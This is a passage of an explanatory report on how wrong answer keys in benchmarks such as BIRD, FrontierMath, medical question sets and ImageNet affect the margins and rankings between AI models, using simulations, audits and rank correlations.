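| Group | Items | Chance that the key is wrong | Average xᵢ | Variance of xᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 440 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Only A right | 20 | 15% | +0.745 | 0.40 |
| Only B right | 12 | 15% | −0.745 | 0.40 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
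| Both wrong, different answers | 8 | 50% | 0 | 0.40 |

An item credited only to A stays with A in 85 per cent of the draws, passes to B in 10.5 per cent (0.15 × 0.70) and goes to neither in the other 4.5 per cent. Its average contribution to A's lead is therefore 0.85 − 0.105 = 0.745. A has 20 such items and B has 12, so the average gap is 8 × 0.745, or about 6 items. This is smaller than the recorded gap of 8 because A has more items that can be lost to label errors.

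The variances add up to 40 × 0.40 = 16, which gives a standard deviation of 4 items. In the middle 95 per cent of the draws, the gap runs from −2 to 14 items, or −0.4 to 2.8 points. This margin covers only label error. A is ahead in about 91 per cent of the draws, the models tie in about 3 per cent, and B is ahead in the rest.

An analyst who spread the same 23 wrong keys evenly over all 500 items would be much more confident in A's lead, because the discordant items would have an error rate of only 4.6 per cent. The average gap would be 7.4 items with a standard deviation of 2.2, and A would lead in more than 99 per cent of the draws.

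Each trial can include sampling error by first drawing 500 items at random from the benchmark, with replacement, and then drawing their keys. This simulates how the models might compare on a fresh set of similar questions with correct keys. The standard deviation rises to 5.8 items, and A leads in about 83 per cent of the trials.

In this example, an analyst can calculate the mean and standard deviation of G by hand because G is a sum of independent items. Simulation becomes useful when the error rates are uncertain, errors occur in clusters, or the analyst wants the chance of a tie or the ranks of twenty models.

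### Why both models must share each draw

Simulating a margin of error for each model's score separately and then combining the two gives the wrong margin for the gap, because a wrong key is wrong for both models. On the February 2100 item, separate draws could take 29 as correct when scoring A and 28 when scoring B, and so count both models as right.

In the example, label error gives A's score a variance of 14.1 and B's a variance of 13.8. If the draws were independent, the gap would have a variance equal to their sum, 28.0, and a standard deviation of 5.3 items instead of 4.0. A would seem to stay ahead in only 85 per cent of the draws.

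Independent draws introduce two errors that partly cancel. They add a variance of 18.3 from the 460 items on which the models gave the same answer, although correcting those keys can't change the gap. On the other 40 items, they give a variance of 9.6 instead of the correct 16, because they don't account for B often gaining a point when A loses one. For two models that gave different answers on more items, independent draws could therefore make the margin too narrow.

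Resampling methods for sampling error already compare models on the same random draws. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of legal annotation, draws 10,000 random sets of court opinions, uses the same sets for every model, and calculates the differences between models within each set. It holds the experts' annotations fixed, so its intervals don't account for label error.

Some errors affect each model separately, while others affect all models at once. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models understand how the running time of code grows with its input, simulates both kinds. When models predict a program's complexity, they are all graded against the same label, so the simulation changes that label for all of them. The grader measures each program that a model writes separately, so for this task the simulation changes each verdict independently. At most 3 of the 66 pairs among the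 12 models changed order under any of the conditions tested.

### The assumption the answer depends on

The example assumes that wrong keys are equally common among A's wins and B's wins. Changing the two rates together has a moderate effect, but the lead can disappear if they differ.

| Wrong keys among A's 20 wins | Wrong keys among B's 12 wins | Average gap (items) | Standard deviation | A leads in |
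|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7.3 | 2.8 | 99% of draws |
| 15% | 15% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 91% |
| 30% | 30% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 76% |
| 25% | 5% | 0.5 | 4.1 | 51% |
| 5% | 25% | 11.4 | 3.6 | over 99% |

The last two rows imply 5.6 and 4.0 wrong keys among the 32 discordant items, close to the 4.8 in the original example. Although the total number of errors hardly changes, A is about as likely as not to lead in one case and nearly certain to lead in the other.

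With r_A and r_B for the two rates, the average gap is

8 − 34r_A + 20.4r_B.

The average gap would disappear if both rates reached 59 per cent, or if r_A reached 33 per cent while r_B stayed at 15 per cent.

Either rate could be higher. If A has memorised some of the wrong keys, they will be among its wins and raise r_A. If A is simply the stronger model, r_B will probably be higher, because a key is more likely to be wrong when the weaker model matches it and the stronger one contradicts it. But an analyst can't assume that A is stronger when that is what the comparison is meant to test, so both rates have to come from an audit.

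The other assumptions matter less. The 1 per cent rate on items that both models won and the rate on items where they gave the same wrong answer have no effect on the gap. The chance that the losing model is right when the key is wrong has a small effect. Lowering that chance from 70 per cent to zero changes the average gap to 6.8 items, and raising it to 100 per cent changes the gap to 5.6.

Uncertainty about the error rates also matters mainly when the rates for A's wins and B's wins can differ. Suppose the 15 per cent comes from an audit that found 5 wrong keys among 38 discordant items from similar comparisons. If each trial draws one rate from the resulting beta distribution and uses it for both models, the standard deviation stays at about 4.0 items. If A's wins and B's wins each have their own audit of that size, and each trial draws a separate rate for each, the standard deviation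 rises to 4.5 items and A leads in about 89 per cent of trials.

### Which items to check first

Checking an item removes its share of the variance, so checking the items with the highest variance first reduces the margin of error fastest. In the example, all the variance comes from 40 items: the 32 discordant ones and the 8 on which both models were wrong in different ways. Checking all 40 removes all the label error from this gap if the checkers make no mistakes. Checking 20 of them reduces the standard deviation from 4.0 to 2.8 items. An auditor who picked 40 of the 500 items at random would find only about three that contribute variance, and the standard deviation would fall only to about 3.8.

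The variance of a discordant item depends on the chance r that its key is wrong and the chance s that the losing model is then right:

v = r(1 + 3s) − r²(1 + s)².

For an item both models missed with different answers, the variance is the chance that the key is wrong and one of the two answers is right. In the example, this variance and v, the variance for a discordant item, are both 0.40, so the order of checking doesn't matter. If only 5 per cent of the keys on discordant items were wrong, v would fall to 0.15, and the eight items with two different wrong answers should be checked first.

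The auditor has to check both models' wins. Correcting the keys for A's 20 wins alone would reduce the average gap from 8 items to 2.9, since those corrections can only lower A's score. Correcting the keys for B's 12 wins alone would increase the gap to 11.1. An auditor with limited time can check a random sample of the 40 items, preferably without knowing which model gave which answer.

A targeted audit can't supply an error rate for the whole benchmark, because answer keys are usually wrong more often on items where models differ. Auditors of programming benchmarks also can't safely skip items that both models passed, because two programs may pass the same weak tests when only one of them works. This problem doesn't arise with an answer key, since two models that match it have given the same answer.

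*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) supports prioritising label checks when comparing models. In one experiment, 40 per cent of the labels in an image test set were wrong, which biased the choice between two models. Relabelling a prioritised 10 per cent of the images reduced this bias. The method selected images whose labels looked wrong, whether or not the two models disagreed on them, so some of the relabelling must have been done on images that could not affect the comparison.

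### A published bound for BIRD

*SALUS* contains the closest published calculation of a margin of error for the gap between two models. The calculation covers the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set, which researchers use for public comparisons. BIRD's official leaderboard also uses a hidden test set.

The calculation needs an error rate, which comes from SALUS, the auditing system the paper is named after. SALUS has four language models write their own queries and applies 44 rules to the results. One rule checks whether most of the models agree with the key, and another checks whether the key for a "how many" question counts something. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from how the rules agree with one another. A second stage learns which of the four models to trust for each kind of query.

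On the version of BIRD released in November 2025, the system flagged 571 keys. Its developers compared its flags with the 200 hand-checked items and found that it caught 86 per cent of the faulty keys and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the sound ones. With these rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives an error rate of about 37 per cent, or 564 keys, with a 95 per cent range of 30 to 43 per cent. BIRD's team had just reviewed the benchmark for that release, but 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample remained.

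Correcting one key can change the gap by at most two items. The bound assumes that each of the 564 corrections changes it by two, up or down with equal chances and independently of the others. The standard deviation of the total change is then 2√564 = 47.5 items, or 3.1 points. For 95 per cent confidence in the leader in a one-sided test, the gap must be 1.645 times that, or about 5.1 points. None of the next 20 systems was that far behind the leader.

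By this calculation, a system that leads by 1.6 points has a 70 per cent chance of still leading after correction. The bound grows only with the square root of the error rate, so the exact rate matters little. Jin, Zhu and colleagues found errors in 52.8 per cent of a smaller BIRD set (*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, 2026). If that rate held for all 1,534 items, the bound would rise from 3.1 to 3.7 points.

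The assumption that every correction moves the gap by two items makes the bound very wide. It holds only if the two systems disagreed on every faulty item and each correction transferred the point from one to the other. For the 23 wrong keys in the worked example, the formula would give a standard deviation of 9.6 items instead of 4.0.

The systems' answers allow a much tighter bound. Each xᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1 and is zero when both systems gave the same answer. If two systems have different results on 200 BIRD items and give different wrong answers on another 100, the standard deviation of the gap is at most √300 = 17.3 items, or 1.1 points. The 95 per cent threshold would then be about 1.9 points. This still assumes independent errors and leaves out the fall in the average gap.

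The *SALUS* calculation also leaves out that fall, since it assumes that corrections are as likely to help the leader as to hurt it. But correcting the key on an item that only the leader got credit for can't widen its lead. The leader has more such items than its rival, so corrections will on average shrink the gap unless wrong keys are more common among the items that only the rival got credit for.

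The bound could be too narrow because it assumes that errors are independent. Of the 166 faulty keys the team confirmed by hand, 71 needed a change to the part of the query that limits the number of rows or removes duplicates. For example, one question asks for the accounts of all the clients who meet a condition, but the key returns only one. A system that had learned to make the same mistakes could match many of these wrong keys, and its score would drop each time one of those keys was corrected. If the errors came in groups of four that always moved the gap in the same direction, the bound would double to 6.2 points.

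*SALUS* also compares system rankings on the development items and the hidden test set using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the top 30 systems, τ is 0.664. If the hidden set had perfect keys and the error model were right, τ should be about 0.41. *SALUS* suggests that the two sets share the same kinds of error, so the same systems score well on both, but notes that its error model may overstate the uncertainty. The second explanation is at least as plausible, given how wide the bound is.

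### Simulations in medical AI

Medical AI researchers have applied Monte Carlo simulation more directly to label errors, because doctors often disagree about the right label. In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) studied diagnostic models scored against labels that a language model had extracted from radiology reports. They simulated 10,000 patients and ran 5,000 trials for each combination of error rates. In each trial, they drew the diagnostic model's errors independently of the language model's.

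Even a perfect diagnostic model can look poor in this setting. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the language model labels all of them correctly but also labels 10 per cent of the 9,000 healthy patients as ill. The diagnostic model identifies only the 1,000 real cases, so it appears to have found 53 per cent of the 1,900 patients labelled ill. (The paper's abstract gives this figure for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but that rate would give 69 per cent.) Running more simulation trials doesn't correct this error. For a model that really detects 95 per cent of cases, the entire simulated range fell below 95 per cent once the language model's false-alarm rate rose above 5 per cent.

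These simulations add errors to known true labels, whereas a benchmark analyst has faulty labels and needs to draw possible true ones. They also evaluate each diagnostic model separately. The simulated scores were too low because the errors were independent, but if the diagnostic model shared the language model's mistakes, its score could be too high.

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) come much closer to the procedure for benchmarks in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. They scored four classifiers that identified skin conditions from photographs, choosing among 419 conditions. For each case, several dermatologists had ranked the conditions they considered likely. Earlier work had combined these rankings into a single label treated as correct. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to turn them into a distribution of plausible labels and drew from it 1,000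 times.

In one case, six dermatologists gave different lists of diagnoses, and the top diagnosis varied across the draws between hemangioma, which is usually harmless, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. One classifier's three suggestions included the top diagnosis in 70 per cent of the draws, and another classifier's included it in all of them. The top diagnosis was clearly uncertain for at least a quarter of all cases. Over the whole test set, a classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 per cent between the best and worst draws.

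The distribution of labels comes only from the dermatologists, so no classifier benefits from having its own answers counted as evidence. But the distribution depends on how far the analyst trusts the dermatologists, which Stutz and colleagues had no good way to estimate. They repeated the analysis with different levels of trust, and the measured accuracy changed considerably. The ranking of the four classifiers also changed when the classifiers had to identify the two or three most likely conditions and not just include the top one. That change comes from a different definition of success, not from random variation between draws. The published plots show the spread for each classifier separately, so readers can't see how often one classifier beat another on the same draw.

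Simulation isn't always necessary when several experts have labelled each case. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, replace each yes-or-no label with the share of experts who said yes. An image that six of ten experts consider positive counts as 0.6 positive, while majority voting would treat it the same as a unanimous case. They give exact formulas for two common measures of accuracy, and using them changed which model came first on several tasks. The formulas produce a single score that accounts for disagreement, but no margin of error, so a reader still can't tell whether the new top model's lead is reliable.

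### What exists for language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the full procedure for a current language-model leaderboard, with error rates from an audit, Monte Carlo draws that depend on how the models answered, and a margin of error for each gap. Several papers cover parts of this procedure.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of language-model safety in different countries, uses labels from automated judges. The researchers flipped these labels at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreements. The average rank correlation with the original ranking was between 0.933 and 0.975, depending on the error rates assumed. The paper describes this as stable, but such a correlation can hide changes in order between closely ranked models. In a ranking of ten models, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation only to 0.988. The reported averages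 would correspond to about two to six such swaps per simulation. The paper also says that random flips can't rule out systematic bias.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, held the models' answers fixed and changed about a third of the annotations by one step, matching the rate at which a second annotator disagreed. Over 300 repetitions, the rank correlations stayed above 0.98. Both this study and *XL-SafetyBench* treat the recorded labels as correct and add simulated errors to them. This shows whether errors of this size could disturb a ranking, but the recorded labels already contain errors, so the original ranking may not be the right baseline.

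*UniCode* (2025), a programming benchmark, calculates the effect of faulty tasks without simulation. It derives confidence bounds for a model's score from the share of faulty tasks, the model's accuracy on sound tasks and its pass rate on faulty ones. Applying this to a gap would require a separate pass rate on faulty tasks for each model, the same information that r_A and r_B provide in the worked example.

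The full procedure needs little computing, but it requires both models' answers to every item and an audit that records how each model answered the checked items. Leaderboards that publish only total scores don't allow this, because the totals don't show which items are discordant. Two models with scores of 92.0 and 90.4 per cent could have as few as 8 discordant items or as many as 88, and the possible effect of wrong keys on their gap differs greatly between the two cases.

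## What happened to rankings when benchmarks were corrected

Once auditors have corrected a benchmark, researchers can rescore every model and see whether the order changes. Large increases in scores don't necessarily change it, because a trailing model moves ahead only if its gain exceeds the leader's by more than the original gap. If A leads B by 2 points and the correction raises both scores by 20, A still leads by 2. If the correction raises B's score by 3 points and leaves A's unchanged, B moves ahead.

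### An early warning from ten test sets

The best-known early example is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong, averaged over ten test sets. A program flagged labels that a trained classifier confidently contradicted, then paid workers checked the flagged items and confirmed about half of them as errors.

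Northcutt and colleagues re-scored 34 published classifiers on ImageNet. Leaving out the mislabelled images barely changed the ranking, but it nearly reversed when they scored the classifiers only on images whose labels the workers had corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place by the old labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last place to first.

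Part of that reversal is arithmetic, because a classifier that matches the label on a mislabelled image is wrong. A classifier that does well on such images by the old labels therefore tends to do badly by the new ones. Still, the classifiers that matched the wrong labels were mostly the larger networks, probably because they had learned the annotators' habits from training images with similar mistakes.

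Northcutt and colleagues tested how common mislabelled images would have to be to change the overall ranking of models. They removed correctly labelled images from the test set, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once that share had risen by 6 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, VGG-11 overtook the larger VGG-19 after a rise of 5 points.

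Volkov and colleagues later found about that many errors in the real ImageNet, but their new labels raised the accuracy of conventional classifiers by no more than 1.2 per cent. ResNet-50 leads ResNet-18 by about 6 points, so the new labels are very unlikely to have reversed their order. The errors that Northcutt and colleagues' program missed may lower the measured accuracy of large and small networks by about the same amount.

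### FrontierMath, where 42 per cent of the problems changed

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Its first version had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 350 and scores models on the rest. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks the result. The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, so a model will almost never match an incorrect answer key by luck.

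Early estimates of FrontierMath's error rate were low. A second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru. The two wrong answers are 6 per cent of the sample, close to the 7 per cent in Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*.

On 11 May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, after a human review. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and 5 removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. The changes affected 147 of the 350 problems, or 42 per cent, which is six times the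 earlier estimate.

The early reviewers may have been closer than the 7 per cent suggests. If the six problems with missing assumptions were separate from the two with wrong answers, the reviewers had found faults in 8 of 35 problems, or 23 per cent. If those 35 problems were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 39 per cent.

Epoch AI announced the new version in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), saying that model rankings were similar but scores were "higher across the board". The announcement gives figures for only one model, Claude Fable 5, which scored 87 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4.

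Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, an older model, scored 50 per cent on Tiers 1–3 and 38 per cent on Tier 4 of the uncorrected version. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, lists 82.5 and 58.5 per cent for the corrected version. On Tiers 1–3, that is a rise from 145 of 290 problems to 235 of 285.

The faults are enough to explain this rise. If they fall at random and always cost the model its point, a true score of 82.5 per cent on a set with 42.7 per cent faulty problems becomes

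0.825 × (1 − 0.427) = 0.47,

or 47 per cent, slightly less than the 50 per cent that Epoch AI recorded.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consulting firm Digital Applied, gives more scores for Tier 4 and takes the new ones from a secondary leaderboard. The table shows four systems, with problem counts calculated from the percentages. The old score for GPT-5.5 Pro is the least well documented.

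| System | Old Tier 4 | Corrected Tier 4 | Place among the four, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 1st, 2nd |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | about 40% (19 of 48) | 78.0% (32 of 41) | 2nd, 1st |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% (18 of 48) | 58.5% (24 of 41) | 3rd, 4th |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 4th, 3rd |

Digital Applied attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise from 35 to 73 per cent to the correction, but the problem counts make that barely possible. Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. A score of 72.5 per cent fits 29 of 40, so one of the 41 remaining problems presumably went unscored. If GPT-5.5 performed the same on the unchanged problems, it could have reached at most 17 + 12 = 29 correct answers, and only if all 17 of its earlier correct answers were on unchanged problems and it then solved all 12 corrected ones.

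That is possible, but some of the rise more likely came from the new run, through luck or different settings. Part of it also came from the smaller denominator. Removing seven problems that a model had failed raises its score from 17 of 48 (35 per cent) to 17 of 41 (41 per cent) with no new correct answers.

The table also casts some doubt on the claim that the rankings stayed similar, because two of the six pairs of systems changed order. GPT-5.5 Pro overtook the co-mathematician, and GPT-5.5 overtook GPT-5.4 Pro. Digital Applied concluded that the order had survived, but its own table has both old and new scores for only two of these systems, the co-mathematician and GPT-5.5.

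Neither swap is good evidence that one system is better. GPT-5.5 Pro now leads the co-mathematician by one problem, and on the old version GPT-5.4 Pro led GPT-5.5 by one. The co-mathematician also scored its 48 per cent without the computing limits that applied to the other systems. The error bars on the new scores, which cover only sampling error, correspond to 95 per cent margins of roughly 13 to 15 points either way. Epoch AI's "similar" is therefore fair for the field as a whole, but the old Tier 4 could not measure the differences between these four systems that people would have relied on to choose one.

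### Medical questions: 125 removed and one tie broken

Rankings usually change less when a correction affects fewer items. *From Small to Large* audited medical answer keys and upheld complaints about 125 of the 3,076 questions in its set, which came from four benchmarks. It then re-scored its twelve models after dropping those questions rather than changing their keys. Every model gained two to three points. The paper reports that the order stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had been tied at 86.83 per cent, now scored 89.87 and 89.56.

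Flash and Pro were tied before the correction, each matching the answer key on 2,671 questions. On the 2,951 questions that remained, Flash matched it on 2,652 and Pro on 2,643, because Pro had matched the key on 28 of the dropped questions and Flash on only 19. Flash's lead of nine questions, or 0.3 percentage points, is well within sampling error.

Much of the general rise in scores came from 65 dropped questions that all twelve models had missed. Removing a question that every model missed raises every score without changing the order. Removing those 65 alone would lift a model from 86.8 to 88.7 per cent.

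Only the other 60 could have changed the order. The auditor found them among 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, so the audit tested the top of the ranking more thoroughly than the rest. The auditor examined none of another 1,076 questions that separated some of the twelve models but not the leading four. Llama 4 Maverick leads Mistral Large 3 by just eight questions, and many of the questions that produced that lead may be among those 1,076.

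Dropping questions is also a milder test than correcting them. Dropping a question can change the gap between two models by only one point, whereas correcting its key can change the gap by two, by taking a point from one model and giving it to the other. On 45 of the questions that every model had missed, the second reviewer preferred an answer that at least eight of the twelve models had given. If the keys had been changed to those answers, the models that gave them would have gained a point on each question and the others nothing. The researchers did not have a clinician check the flagged questions, but they released them for others to review.

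### ImageNet-Hard and what a high rank correlation can hide

Researchers usually summarise changes in the ranking of a hundred models with a single number. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) re-scored 103 image classifiers on ImageNet-Hard, a set of 10,980 pictures. Its makers kept pictures that CLIP, a widely used image model, got wrong in all 324 zoomed crops. A model also fails on every crop if the label is wrong, so this kind of filter keeps mislabelled pictures as well as hard ones.

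About half of the pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, which Volkov and colleagues had relabelled. Guo matched 5,646 of them to the originals. Among the 5,464 with a clear verdict, 32 per cent had no correct label among the benchmark's accepted answers. By the same annotations, 11.1 per cent of the labels in ImageNet as a whole are wrong.

How much the scores rose depended on whether the re-scoring kept the old labels. When Guo kept them and also accepted the newly found classes, the best model went from 62.5 to 70.5 per cent. That method cannot lower a model's score, because it still gives credit for matching a wrong label. Guo therefore also tried accepting only the classes that annotators had found in the picture, which was possible for 4,767 pictures. On those, the same model went from 64.3 to 65.3 per cent. The rise was small because the model gained credit on 26 per cent of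 the pictures it had failed but lost it on 13 per cent of the larger number it had passed.

For the order of the models, Guo used Kendall's τ, the pair-by-pair measure that *SALUS* applied to BIRD. N models form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If D of these pairs change order and there are no ties, then

τ = 1 − 2D / (N(N − 1)/2).

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. A τ of 0.90 means that 5 per cent of the pairs changed order.

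Guo found a τ of 0.90, with a 95 per cent range of 0.86 to 0.92, on a sample of 598 ImageNet-Hard pictures whose corrected labels came from two AI models. On the human-relabelled pictures with the stricter scoring, τ was 0.93. The 103 models form 5,253 pairs, so a τ of 0.90 still means that about 260 pairs changed order and that the average model swapped places with about five others. At 0.93, about 180 pairs changed order.

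Kendall's τ also doesn't show where in the ranking the changes happened. It counts every pair of models equally, and in a large field most pairs are far enough apart to keep their order under almost any correction. Leaderboard readers care mostly about a few pairs at the top, which hardly affect τ.

| Models ranked | Change in order | Pairs reversed | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The two swaps on FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.33 |
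| 30 | The same two swaps, with no other changes | 2 of 435 | 0.99 |
| 103 | Top ten in reverse order | 45 of 5,253 | 0.98 |
| 103 | First place falls to last | 102 of 5,253 | 0.96 |

The corrected FrontierMath leaderboard had about 30 models in June 2026, so rows one and two describe the same event. The first value alone makes the ranking look unstable, while the second makes it look nearly perfect.

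How far the leading models moved is a more useful measure. On the human-relabelled half of ImageNet-Hard, models in the top ten moved by up to two places. Counting reversals only among pairs of models that were originally within a point or two of each other would be better still, because those are the pairs whose order label errors could plausibly change.

### BIRD, where the order fell apart

The clearest contrary case is BIRD, the benchmark of database questions. Jin, Zhu and colleagues estimated its error rate and corrected a subset of its development questions. They then ran all 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard on both the original and corrected versions of that subset.

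The systems' scores changed by between a 7 per cent fall and a 31 per cent rise, relative to their old scores. At those extremes, two systems that had both scored 60 would end up at about 56 and 79. Systems moved as many as nine places up or down the rankings.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues compared the rankings of 16 systems on the original and corrected subsets using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was only 0.32, but with so few systems the 95 per cent range is wide, from about −0.2 to 0.7.

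Most of the disruption to the ranking seems to have come from correcting the questions, though a small subset can also produce an unusual ranking by chance. On the original keys, the ranking on the subset had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, so the questions were reasonably representative.

Some systems' scores fell after BIRD was corrected, which can happen only if queries marked correct under the old answer key are marked wrong under the new one. Some of these systems had evidently learned to write queries the way the annotators did, including their mistakes.

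### Why some rankings survive

If errors lower all models' scores at random, correcting them should on average widen the gaps between models and keep their order. The results on the medical questions roughly fit this pattern. Models gained between two and three points, so the correction could close only gaps of about a point or less. Five of the eleven gaps between neighbouring models were that small, including the tie, and the ranking changed only for the tied models.

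On FrontierMath Tier 4, the four systems gained between about 21 and 38 points after the corrections. This 17-point spread could overturn even a fairly large lead. How much gains can differ depends on the share of faulty questions. Models' gains cannot differ much if 4 per cent of the questions are dropped, but they can if 40 per cent change.

Hard benchmarks are more exposed to label errors because people build them by keeping the examples that models get wrong, which include mislabelled ones. Guo simulated this filtering on ImageNet's validation set. Of the pictures that a single ResNet-50 had misclassified, 28 per cent had a wrong label, and the figure rose to 61 per cent for pictures that 66 classifiers had all misclassified. Not every benchmark of this kind has so many errors. In a sample from ImageNet-A, another set of pictures that models had misclassified, one annotator found wrong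 labels on only 10 per cent. Its makers had selected clear pictures of single objects by hand after filtering.

However, a high error rate alone does not scramble a ranking. On ImageNet-Hard, about a third of the pictures lacked a correct label, yet 95 per cent or more of the pairs of models kept their order after correction. One reason is that many of the models were far apart in ability. BIRD's leading systems are much closer together, and the top 21 all fall within the margin that *SALUS* calculated for label error.

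Errors that affect some models more than others can change a ranking even if few items are wrong. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two maths problems in the old FrontierMath Tier 4, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One had a faulty grader, and re-grading the saved answers gave a point each to five entries, all versions of GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI reran it on every model that had scored above 10 per cent. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its "high" setting solved it.

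These two entries each gained two points out of 48, or 4.2 percentage points, while no model from another developer gained any. This may simply be because the GPT-5.2 models were the strongest at the time and the problems were hard. But repairing only 4 per cent of the items would have moved a rival from one problem ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro to one behind.

Similarly, on ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues' new labels raised the scores of multimodal language models much more than those of conventional classifiers. Such a correction could move many language models past classifiers that had been a few points ahead, while barely changing the order within each group.

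### What re-scoring leaves open

Re-scoring a benchmark shows only the effect of the errors that auditors found. For ImageNet-A, Guo had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the labels and counted an error only when both agreed. The scores changed little, but this is almost no evidence about the ranking, because the judges had caught only one of the 14 errors that a human annotator found in the same pictures. On pictures from ImageNet-Hard whose true labels were known, they caught 40 per cent of the errors.

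The choice of items to check can also bias the result, as it does when an audit covers only failed items, and so can the choice of models to rerun. Models that had scored 10 per cent or less could not gain points from Epoch AI's second January repair. The difference between an 8-point and a 1-point rise on ImageNet-Hard shows how much such one-sided corrections can affect scores.

AI models that help with the corrections may favour models like themselves. *From Small to Large* avoided the most direct form of this problem by using an auditor from outside the ranking. The problem was harder to avoid on ImageNet-Hard. Guo measured how far a model's accuracy there was above or below what its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet would predict. With the original labels, 22 models trained on images and text averaged 3.7 points below the prediction, but after corrections to the whole benchmark they averaged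 2.1 points above it.

Outside the ImageNet half, those corrections came from the two AI judges, and an image-and-text model had proposed some of the classes they chose from. On the human-relabelled half, the shortfall shrank from 12.5 to 8.4 points but did not disappear. This is a reason to trust the human labels more, but it doesn't prove that the judges were biased, because the two results cover different pictures.

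Many corrections also require new runs. If only the answer key or grader was wrong, evaluators can re-grade the saved answers, and any change in the score comes from the correction. If the question itself was wrong, the models have to answer again. One of the ten public FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1–3 contained a misstatement, and Epoch AI found that several models had been giving the right answer to the problem as written. Their old answers can't show whether they would have solved the intended problem. Epoch AI changed 135 problems on the benchmark, so part of any reordering comes from randomness in the new runs. Separating that randomness from the effect of the corrections would require old and new results for each problem, including the unchanged ones.

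Even careful human annotators may disagree about the corrections. Two teams independently relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and Guo found that they disagree about whether the original label is right for 14 per cent of them. That is more than the 11.1 per cent of labels that one team judged wrong, so a close ranking might hold under one team's corrections but not the other's.

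## Label error beside sampling, repeated runs and graders

Part of the reordering on the corrected FrontierMath may have come from new runs of the models rather than the new answer keys. Most published gaps between models also include error from more than one source. Metrologists separate these sources with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists each one and how it combines with the others. The budget for a gap between two models has five main entries.

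| Source | Random or systematic | Do both models share it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label error | Systematic, because every run reuses the same keys | They share the keys, but a wrong key changes the gap only if it treats them differently | Checking keys |
| Sampling error | Random, if the items stand for a larger set | They answer the same items, so much of it cancels | More items |
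| Variation between runs | Random | No | More runs |
| Grader error | Mostly systematic | They share the grader, but it may misjudge one model more often | Checking verdicts, or a better grader |
| Test settings | Systematic | Only if both run in the same set-up, and even then the effects can differ | Using one set-up for both, then repeating with another |

Variances add if the errors are independent and no error is counted twice. Luck in A's run is independent of luck in B's, so those two variances add. An analyst corrects for a known bias instead of including it in the sum. If a grader is known to have taken 5 points from A and 1 from B, the gap needs a 4-point correction, and only the uncertainty in that correction adds to the variance.

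### Luck within a run

Two runs can get the same score by solving different problems. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 old Tier 4 problems in its web app and six when Epoch AI ran it on Epoch AI's usual software. Together the two runs solved eight different problems, so each solved two that the other missed.

Such disagreements can be used to estimate the variation between runs. If a model solves item i with probability pᵢ, the number it solves in one run has variance Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and two runs disagree on an average of Σ 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) items. The variance of one run can therefore be estimated as half the number of items on which two runs disagree. GPT-5 Pro's runs disagreed on four problems, which gives a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4 problems, or 2.9 points. If two models each varied this much and were run once, run variation alone would give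 the gap between them a margin of error of about 8 points either way. This estimate rests on only four problems, though, and the change from the web app to Epoch AI's software may explain some of the disagreement.

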